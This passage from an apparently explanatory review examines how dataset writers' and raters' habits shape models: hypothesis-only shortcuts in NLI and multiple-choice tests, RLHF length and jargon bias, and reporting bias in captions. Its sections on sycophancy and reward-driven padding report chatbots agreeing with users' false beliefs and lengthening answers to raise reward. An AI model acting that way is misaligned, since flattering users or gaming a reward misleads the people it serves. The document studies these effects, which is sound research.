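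Adding a code that identified each example's writer raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, so knowing who wrote an example helps to predict its answer. A 1.7-point rise on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance.

BERT could also identify some writers from the text alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, and below 0.5 for those of MultiNLI.

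The last test used examples by writers who had contributed nothing to the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on examples from each of the five groups of new writers than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two collections, it was lower for only about half the groups.

Geva and colleagues tested whether some people write harder questions. For each of the most productive writers in turn, they moved 10% to 30% of the writer's examples from the test set to the training set, and removed other training examples to keep the training set the same size. Accuracy on the two question collections rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. So the model had lacked experience of the writer's style, and the questions weren't especially hard.

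Accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed when the test examples came from new writers, so personal style matters little in that dataset. Yet Gururangan and colleagues could correctly label more than half of it from the hypotheses alone. MultiNLI's 380 writers evidently shared many of their habits, and a test set written by other people would probably contain the same ones.

### From a worker's shortcuts to a model's score

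In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and logged the time and keystrokes each question took. They also measured how often a worker wrote the right answer before the wrong ones, took it from the first or last sentence of the passage, copied the passage's wording, or reused wording from earlier questions.

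Forty-nine of the workers then took tests made up of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Their results correlated moderately with several of the measures, and most strongly with a score that combined them. This suggests that the measures reflect a general tendency to take mental shortcuts, although they don't show what a worker was thinking.

The researchers next tested models with either the passage or the question removed. Guessing among the four options would get 25% right, but a model got 42.4% without the passage and 59.5% without the question. These models did best on questions from the workers who took the most shortcuts. A worker's speed was a fairly weak predictor of which questions the models would do well on. Where the worker found the answer, when they wrote it down and how much wording they reused were better predictors.

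Finally, Malaviya and colleagues trained a model on questions from the third of workers with the highest combined scores. It got 83.4% of the remaining questions right, compared with 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. The difference may be due to poorer training data or to a harder test, because the remaining questions came from the more careful workers. The evidence for this last link, from workers' shortcuts to a worse model, is therefore the weakest of the three.

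### Questions written in front of the picture

The workers who wrote questions for VQA, a 2015 collection of questions about pictures for testing models, could see each picture as they tried to stump an imaginary robot. People who can see a picture seldom ask about things that aren't in it, so a question about a clock tower usually means that the picture has one. *Visual Dialog* (2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

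Other stock answers were often right. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". These patterns may come more from what people photograph than from how workers wrote questions.

Visual question answering models often learned to repeat one answer to a question across different pictures. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) examined 263 questions that workers had each asked about at least 25 pictures. For about 40% of these questions, each of two models repeated one answer for at least half the pictures. The models were more accurate on these questions than on the whole test (60% against 57% for one model and 73% against 60% for the other). One reason is that workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when the picture showed snow on the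 ground, so a model could answer correctly without using the picture.

*Visual Dialog* reduced the problem by hiding the picture from the person asking questions. The second version of VQA instead paired each question with two similar pictures with different answers.

Models can still answer many newer test questions without the picture. *MMGist* (2026) reports that language models given only the text got 66.7% right on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. Some of this success comes from wording that makes only one answer plausible. The rest comes from general knowledge, such as how a volcano works, which can make the diagram unnecessary.

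Tests of whether a model can recognise an unanswerable question have a clearer flaw. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of the questions. In two parts of an existing benchmark, the classifiers separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, because the benchmark's makers had created the unanswerable ones by removing options or using standard templates.

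The flaw is avoidable. The classifiers did no better than chance on a new set of 300 questions from the same researchers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1% to 9% without the picture.

### Wrong options

People who write multiple-choice questions have to invent plausible wrong answers, and they often do it in a recognisable way. *See or Recall* (2025) gives an example from a test of chart reading. The question asks for the range of values in a chart, and the options are 35–65, 48.36–60.95, 37.04–48.36 and 37.04–60.95. Without the chart, a model chose the last option and was right 90% of the time. The two options before it look like pieces of the full range, and joined together they make exactly the last option.

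Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how common clues to the right answer are in multiple-choice options. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on options it hadn't trained on.

| Test | Right from the options alone | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
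| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro | 51% | 10% |

The original TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a known flaw because the right answer was often the odd one out. The second version fixes this by giving each question only one wrong option, but the trained model still learned other differences between right and wrong answers.

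MMLU uses questions from real examinations. To make the test harder, MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number of choices per question from four to ten. The model's lead over guessing rose from 14 points to 31, so the added options seem to have been easier to spot as wrong than the original ones.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found other faults in these options by using language models to check questions against a teachers' list of writing errors. In MMLU-Pro, 17% of questions had implausible wrong options, compared with 7% in MMLU, and 22% had more than one right answer, compared with 10%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the answer is "zero", but the added options include "does not change".

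### Language models as writers

Developers now often have a language model write whole examples, which is cheaper than paying people. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral a third of SNLI's training premises and nearly the same instructions its workers had received. They trained BERT to guess the labels from the hypotheses alone. It was right 72% of the time on the human hypotheses and 86% to 96% on the models' hypotheses.

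The models repeated themselves far more than the workers did. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 sentences, mostly to contradict what people in the premise were doing. A simple classifier using only the ten most informative words labelled over 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly, but did little better than guessing on the workers' hypotheses.

Like the workers, the models seem to have copied from the instructions. Llama 2 used "Someone" 4,092 times, almost always in neutral sentences, and the prompt's example of a neutral sentence contains that word. The models also shared some of the workers' own habits. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on new human-written ones.

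Checking the labels wouldn't have exposed the problem. When Proebsting and Poliak reviewed 300 examples from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied examples, especially if prompted to.

In *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset that tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, two language models scored only 21% to 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33% expected from guessing. This suggests that the dataset lacks the flaw, but the models hadn't been trained on its hypotheses, so they had no chance to learn its writers' habits. Such training can make a large difference. Qwen3-4B's score from MMLU-Pro's answer options alone rose from 23% to 41% after Chandak and colleagues trained it on that task.

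### Do models use the clues?

A classifier that receives only the hypothesis has to use clues such as the word "not". A model that also receives the premise might solve the task properly, so models trained on a flawed dataset do not necessarily learn its flaws.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models used the same clues as their classifier. They split the test examples into those the classifier had labelled correctly and those it hadn't. On SNLI, the best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the model used the same clues, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

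Workers also wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailments contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 such entailments in MultiNLI's training data and only 261 counterexamples. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues wrote new examples in which this suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

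The HANS test set contains pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second doesn't follow from it. HANS also has pairs with the same overlap where the second sentence does follow, so a model that relies on matching words will get half the test right.

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did well on its test set. On HANS, they nearly always recognised entailments, but in most cases they got less than 10% of the other pairs right. BERT scored zero on pairs where the only difference was that the subject and object had swapped places. People recruited on Mechanical Turk scored 75% on the entailments and 77% on the other pairs, so the other pairs weren't inherently harder.

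McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, about 8% of its original size. Most of the models then did very well, but one that ignores word order did not. The others had been able to learn the difference, but MultiNLI had too few examples that required it. The improvement didn't always extend to kinds of sentences missing from the added examples.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used parts of HANS to test general-purpose language models. GPT-4 made no mistakes when the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise but didn't follow from it. It scored 73.5% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise that didn't follow from it. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 6.0% on those pairs, and 99.7% when such a stretch did follow.

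They also tested the effect of negation by adding an irrelevant truth, such as "and green is not red", to ordinary MultiNLI hypotheses. This doesn't change the right label, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Odd wording may explain part of the drop, since adding phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%. The accuracy figures don't show whether the extra errors were false contradictions. These models also learned from far more than SNLI and MultiNLI, so the weakness can't be traced to the workers who wrote those collections.

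The objection is stronger for multiple-choice tests. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three of the models wrote for their answers.

Some of the strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real ARC question in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly. A written explanation may not reflect how a model chose, and the researchers treat it only as soft evidence.

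The *BenchMarker* audit by Balepur and colleagues made the same distinction in 12 tests. It counted a question as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options alone without inferring the question. This lowered the share of TruthfulQA questions counted as flawed from 83% to 6%. The real share may be higher, because 47% of the test's questions appear online and a model might have memorized some of them. The audit could also miss clues that a model would find only after training on the options. But when the researchers removed every question they had flagged for shortcuts, the ranking of ten language models did not change.

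## Annotators who compare answers

Some annotators only pick the better of two answers. When developers train a chatbot on these choices, a slight preference among the annotators can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

### From a choice to a reward

Developers usually train a chatbot on raters' choices in two stages, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, a network that scores each answer, to predict which answer the raters picked. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model.

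Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives in its standard form. If answers A and B have rewards *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal rewards give 50%, and only the difference between the rewards matters.

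*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a collection of human judgements on answers to open-ended questions. If length were the only thing that affected their choice, the formula would fit best with the longer answer's reward higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23.

Let λ be the strength of the second stage's penalty for drifting. The chatbot that best balances reward and penalty multiplies its original odds of giving the long answer by e<sup>0.23/λ</sup>. Singhal and colleagues normally set λ to 0.04, which makes the factor about 300. A chatbot that originally gave the long answer half the time would then give it 99.7% of the time, or 87% with a stronger penalty of 0.12. Real training falls short of this ideal balance but pushes in the same direction, because it favors answers that score well rather than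 matching the raters' 56 to 44 split.

Raters might favour long answers to save effort, much as workers who write examples reuse easy tricks. Seeing that an answer is long takes a moment, while checking whether it is right takes several minutes. Or raters might like the extra detail, and the chatbot's users may like it too. A reward model can't distinguish these cases because, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, preference labels record which answer won but not why.

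### Length

Singhal and colleagues traced answer length through the whole process in three datasets. Human raters made the choices in WebGPT, and readers' upvotes determined them in Stack, which holds technical questions from Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one under instructions designed to make it worse, so nobody compared them.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
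| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training on the reward (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length afterwards (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in reward not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

A token is a word or part of a word. For the last row, the researchers compared the rewards of similar-length answers before and after training. In WebGPT, the reward for these answers rose by almost nothing, so the chatbot had raised its reward by writing more. The WebGPT reward model matched the raters' choices on 61.5% of pairs, about six percentage points more than always picking the longer answer would have.

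The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a chosen length. Language models stood in for raters. The resulting chatbot beat the original in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, and the chatbot trained in the normal way did so in 58%. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot gave even longer text but won only 48% of the time. The penalty for drifting from the original chatbot may have led the new one to lengthen its answers with description instead of repetition.

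Hurried paid raters can't explain the preference for longer answers in all three collections, because Stack Exchange readers vote without pay, often on answers they need, and RLCD had no raters. Longer answers may have been better on average. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it. In an experiment by Bu and colleagues, described in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two methods of weakening the link between reward and length more than doubled the failures on requests where raters wanted the longer answer. The preference for length is therefore at least partly a preference for the extra content.

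### Padding, lists and jargon

Separating length from content requires adding words that contribute nothing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length and made similar changes for four other features: list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that both would contain any traces of rewriting.

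For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided. The researchers also scored the pairs with four reward models trained on Skywork, a mixture of preference datasets. The reward models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on about 15% for lists. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

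Part of this gap comes from the way the comparison works. Suppose 55% of raters prefer jargon and a reward model learns exactly that. It will score the jargon version slightly higher in every matched pair, so that version will win 100% of the time. The opposite signs of the two averages are harder to explain this way, because a reward model that had learned people's preferences accurately would lean in the same direction as they do.

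Skywork's labels offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, where little else differed, people preferred lists more strongly than in the training data and jargon less strongly.

This is some of the best evidence for separating the two explanations. People chose lists even when the content stayed the same, so they seem to like lists themselves. Jargon did better in the training data than in the matched pairs, perhaps because it came with more expert answers or because hurried raters took it as a sign of expertise. The people who judged the matched pairs had less opportunity to rush, since they had to justify each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs per study. But they lived in the United States and Britain, and may have differed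 from Skywork's raters in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature is easier to notice when it is isolated.

Annotators may like lists partly because lists take less time and effort to read. A list that saves effort would still benefit users, unlike one that only makes a wrong answer look organised. Not everyone wants more formatting, however. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test for reward models from votes by users of Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. In every pair of answers in the test, the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting.

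### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs, even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing preference data. The analysis found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

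Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a leaning enters the reward. For a user with a false belief, take every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and let *p* be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreement earns the higher average reward exactly when the average of

log [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ]

is above zero. A majority for agreement isn't enough. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.09, and the reward favours correction. A few errors that raters strongly reject can outweigh many that they mildly prefer.

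They then measured the rewards that public reward models give. Their prompts added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, or had the user challenge the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The answers that agreed had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

To test how the reward affected behaviour, the researchers had a chatbot write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Overall, the chatbot was more sycophantic after RLHF training than before it.

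*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions that included a user's suggested answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the suggestion caused the models to switch away from a correct choice in 22% to 55% of cases.

Raters may favour agreement for several reasons. A rater who doesn't check the facts must judge mostly by tone, and agreement sounds helpful. Others may sincerely prefer a supportive reply. Shapira and colleagues add that a rater may share the user's mistake, and they propose comparing raters who wrote the prompt themselves with raters who didn't. If shared mistakes matter, those who wrote the prompt should favour agreement more. To test whether raters favour agreement because they avoid checking, researchers could give some of them the correct answer in advance. If those raters still favoured agreement, the effort of checking couldn't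 be the reason.

People seem to like open flattery less than the word "sycophancy" suggests. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, people chose the flattering version only about half the time.

### Familiar wording

Raters also seem to favour typical text, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They measured an answer's typicality by the probability that a base model, a language model trained only to continue text, gives to its wording.

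Their main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request with equal correctness scores. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score, whichever of two base models they used to measure typicality. In other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those datasets had no separate correctness scores, so some preferred answers may have been more accurate as well as more typical.

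Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

*r* = *r*<sub>true</sub> + α log π<sub>base</sub>

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real usefulness, π<sub>base</sub> is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. (They include a noise term, which has no effect on the result.) If several answers are equally useful, ideal training raises each one's original probability to the power

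γ = 1 + α/λ

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 3, the new probabilities are 78%, 17% and 5%. The favourite joke becomes more common although nobody found it funnier.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula because they come from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

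Answers become less varied during training, but only partly because of training on preferences. Zhang and colleagues scored how much poems differed at successive stages of Tulu-3, an open model. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, then to 10.8% after training on preferences. More than two thirds of the loss came before the preference stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that training on examples can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data, so the large first drop isn't inevitable.

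The two explanations are hard to separate. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better written. A rater may sincerely like a familiar phrase because it takes less effort to read. Equal correctness scores don't show which explanation is right, since a hurried rater may have rushed those scores too.

### "Delve"

Chatbots' best-known verbal habit is overusing words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". In April 2024 Alex Hern, a journalist at the *Guardian*, offered an explanation, which Willison summarises in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*: AI companies often hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a somewhat different vocabulary, and chatbots may have learned that vocabulary from them.

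Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, looked for such a difference. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in medical abstracts since 2020. They counted these words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which they were especially common. This counts against Hern's theory but doesn't refute it. Most of the samples contain only about a million words, so a rare word may appear just a few times.

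They also asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants significantly preferred the version without the words when the other version began with "delve", but otherwise showed no clear preference. By then "delve" was notorious as a sign of AI writing, which may have put them off.

A second experiment avoided some of these problems. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One was the base model, and the other had further training, which included preferences. The further-trained model used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6. Of 32 words that other researchers had listed as overused by chatbots, 28 were more common in the further-trained model's text. Its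 training also included example answers and safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferences.

To test raters directly, they made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. In each pair, one abstract had many of the words Llama had learned to favour and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, who chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. In the idealised calculation used above for length, with λ at 0.04, even this slight preference would multiply the odds of the model producing such a version by about 11.

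The preference is less certain than it looks. The main test treated all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but it tested whether the share differed from zero instead of from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true share could well be 50%. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", it won only 46.6% of the time.

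The experiment also can't test the theory about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing it and 20 other notorious words that people had begun to react against. They had no comparison group from Europe or North America, so even a firm preference among African raters might not be regional. They leave open whether the raters' age, dialect or way of working matters. Most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, which would fit a preference among younger people anywhere.

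Chatbots overuse these words, and in Llama most of the overuse appears after the base model is trained further. Raters' choices are a plausible cause. Nobody has shown that the words come from the English of a particular country, and the one direct check found no sign of it. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek says that people jump to conclusions about AI and language, while "causality is really hard to show".

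### When models do the rating

Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers. Models don't get tired or work for pay, so Shapira and colleagues see feedback based on rules or models as a possible way to avoid human raters' biases.

Using models instead of people to compare answers doesn't reliably remove the preference for sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gemma, an open model from Google, chose between answers under the written principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. These principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave it a positive weight. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, three commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did.

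The chatbot judges may have learned this bias from earlier human choices, which developers use to train most chatbots. But they showed it much more strongly than the people in the experiment did, so copying human taste can't fully explain it. A bias in machine-made labels is also poor evidence that human raters were hasty or shared the preference.

### Hurried raters and careful ones

The most direct test of the effort explanation would give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one with plenty of time and one under the pressure of a real rating job. A preference that comes from saving effort should shrink when people have time, while a sincere one should remain. None of the rater experiments described above did this. Juzek and Ward suspect that rushed raters treat certain words as a sign of quality, but note that recreating real raters' poor working conditions would raise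 ethical problems.

Ordinary quality control can hide the effect. In their 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. Such exclusions remove people who click at random, but they also remove many of the people who skim, whose behavior the effort explanation is about.

Checking whether raters agree with one another doesn't help much either, because hurried raters, like ImageNet's checkers, may all be biased in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for shifts in judgement caused by the raters' condition. Such an audit needs records of how each rater worked, such as the time spent on each pair, similar to those Malaviya and colleagues kept for people writing questions.

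## Captions and text written for an audience

Paid raters and annotators produce only a small part of the text that models learn from. Most of the rest comes from people who left out whatever their readers already knew or didn't need.

### Murder and breathing

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted how often words and phrases appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes that year, but plane crashes came up in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

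They called this mismatch reporting bias and gave two reasons for it. Writers skip what readers can take for granted, and they favour what readers find interesting. For example, few people would write "a man with two legs", but "a man with one leg" is worth mentioning.

The size of the bias depends on what one counts. Gordon and Van Durme also used a program that turned sentences from books, news and blogs into general claims about people. It recorded breathing more often than murder (41,215 times versus 16,890), partly because it discarded mentions of murder that didn't name a victim. Unstated facts can also be inferred from other statements. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have some.

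### Four rules for a caption

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as following a few tacit rules, which he called maxims. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) use these maxims to predict what people leave out when they describe pictures.

| Maxim | What it asks of a writer | A caption it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Say as much as the reader needs and no more | "There are no parrots", for a picture of a dog and a cat |
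| Quality | Say only what you have evidence for | "And after, the ball will fall", for a boy throwing a ball |
| Relevance | Keep to what the reader wants to know | "Six cats", when "a group of cats" would do |
| Manner | Be clear | "A cat left of a dog", which leaves open whose left |

Most of these captions break more than one rule. For example, the ball's fall is also too obvious to mention. But a model would need sentences like these to learn about absence, time, number or position.

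### Green bananas

Colour was an early test of whether models inherit reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" appears 332% more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. They then asked people to rate how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours. Writers put a colour word before the object's name about 5.6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of the time for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

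The researchers tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, language models trained only on text. For objects with one typical colour, the models' answers correlated on average at 0.63 with the word counts and 0.40 with people's ratings. The best model named the usual colour of 43% of these objects, about the same as picking the colour with the highest count for each object (44%).

CLIP can't fill in a missing word, so Paik and colleagues trained a small network to predict colours from each model's output. On new objects, the correlation between its predictions and people's ratings was 0.64 for CLIP and 0.55 for the best text-only model. They concluded that learning from text alone limits what a model can understand, and that pictures partly reduce that limitation.

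Larger text-only models soon did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM five worked examples and asked for the usual colours of objects. The largest versions got 82% and 81% of the single-colour objects right. As GPT-3 grew, its answers at first matched the word counts more closely, but the largest version matched them slightly less and agreed better with people. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may draw on longer passages, or may have learned that "most bananas" calls for a different colour from "a banana".

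### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues exclude colour because a model can learn it separately from the objects that have it. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so captions about black shoes help a model learn what a black horse looks like. The word "before" is harder to learn this way because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

They searched the training text of several models for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. The check removed phrases such as "jeans under $25", where "under" refers to a price. The table gives the estimated share of entries in which the word described something visible in the picture. LAION's captions are alt-text from the web, and paid workers wrote COCO's. The other two rows cover the training data of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, two vision-language models.

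| Training text | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The search used a short list of words, with only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, so it missed captions with "behind" or "beside". Even so, 0.1% of LAION's two billion captions is about two million, which seems like plenty to learn from.

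A CLIP-style model may still learn little about position from those two million captions. It only has to match each caption to the right picture in a batch, and recognizing the mug and the plate is normally enough to match "a mug left of a plate". The position would matter only if the batch also contained a picture of a plate left of a mug.

GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's data, under instructions to mention counts and positions. It mentioned them more often than COCO's workers did, but many of its statements were wrong, such as "left of" for something on the right. Using a model to write captions can therefore add the counts and positions that people leave out without adding reliable information.

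### Four tests and 32 models

Kamath and colleagues tested each skill with photographs:

- For position, there were 412 pictures of two household objects, one of them on, under, left of or right of the other.
- For counting, there were 507 pictures of two to ten things.
- For negation, there were 800 pictures of an object, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". Only one of the four was true.
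- For time, there were 200 pictures taken before or after some event.

The table shows some of the results, as percentages of right answers. Pairs of expert annotators got everything right.

| Model | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (much larger) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
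| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

To find out whether scale helps, they tested 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, length of training and number of training pairs (80 million, 400 million or two billion). Errors on ImageNet fell steeply as computing increased. Counting errors also fell, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Negation errors fell only slightly and stayed near 87%. Extra computing made no difference to errors on position and time.

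LAION's captions also describe counting more often than any other skill, which fits the idea that rare wording causes the failures. However, the counting pictures came from LAION, so the models may have trained on some of them.

Kamath and colleagues also tested a small OpenCLIP model trained with translated captions from other languages. It did worse on everything except negation, where it scored 15.5% instead of 11.5%. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave out the same things. One model is weak evidence for such a broad claim, although Grice's maxims would predict it.

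These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that scale did overcome the bias about colours. The difference in training may explain the conflict. A language model has to predict every word of long documents, including "not" and "before", and those documents contain many indirect clues to ordinary facts. A CLIP-style model learns from short captions and can ignore any word it doesn't need to match captions with images.

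Some evidence suggests that the problem lies more in matching the picture to a caption than in processing the picture. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) used the left-and-right photographs from the same position test and reports that a simple probe could recover left or right from the output of ten image encoders, with scores between 0.77 and 0.99. The output contained the relation, but comparing it with a caption didn't recover it.

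### When an omission misleads

Details missing from captions usually affect a model differently from a common pose in photographs. If captions hardly ever mention left and right, the model has little to learn from and has to guess, much as OpenCLIP did on position. A classifier trained on photographs of anglers holding tench can learn to associate the fish with anglers, though most tench are not in an angler's hands, so it may do worse than guessing when an angler holds up some other fish.

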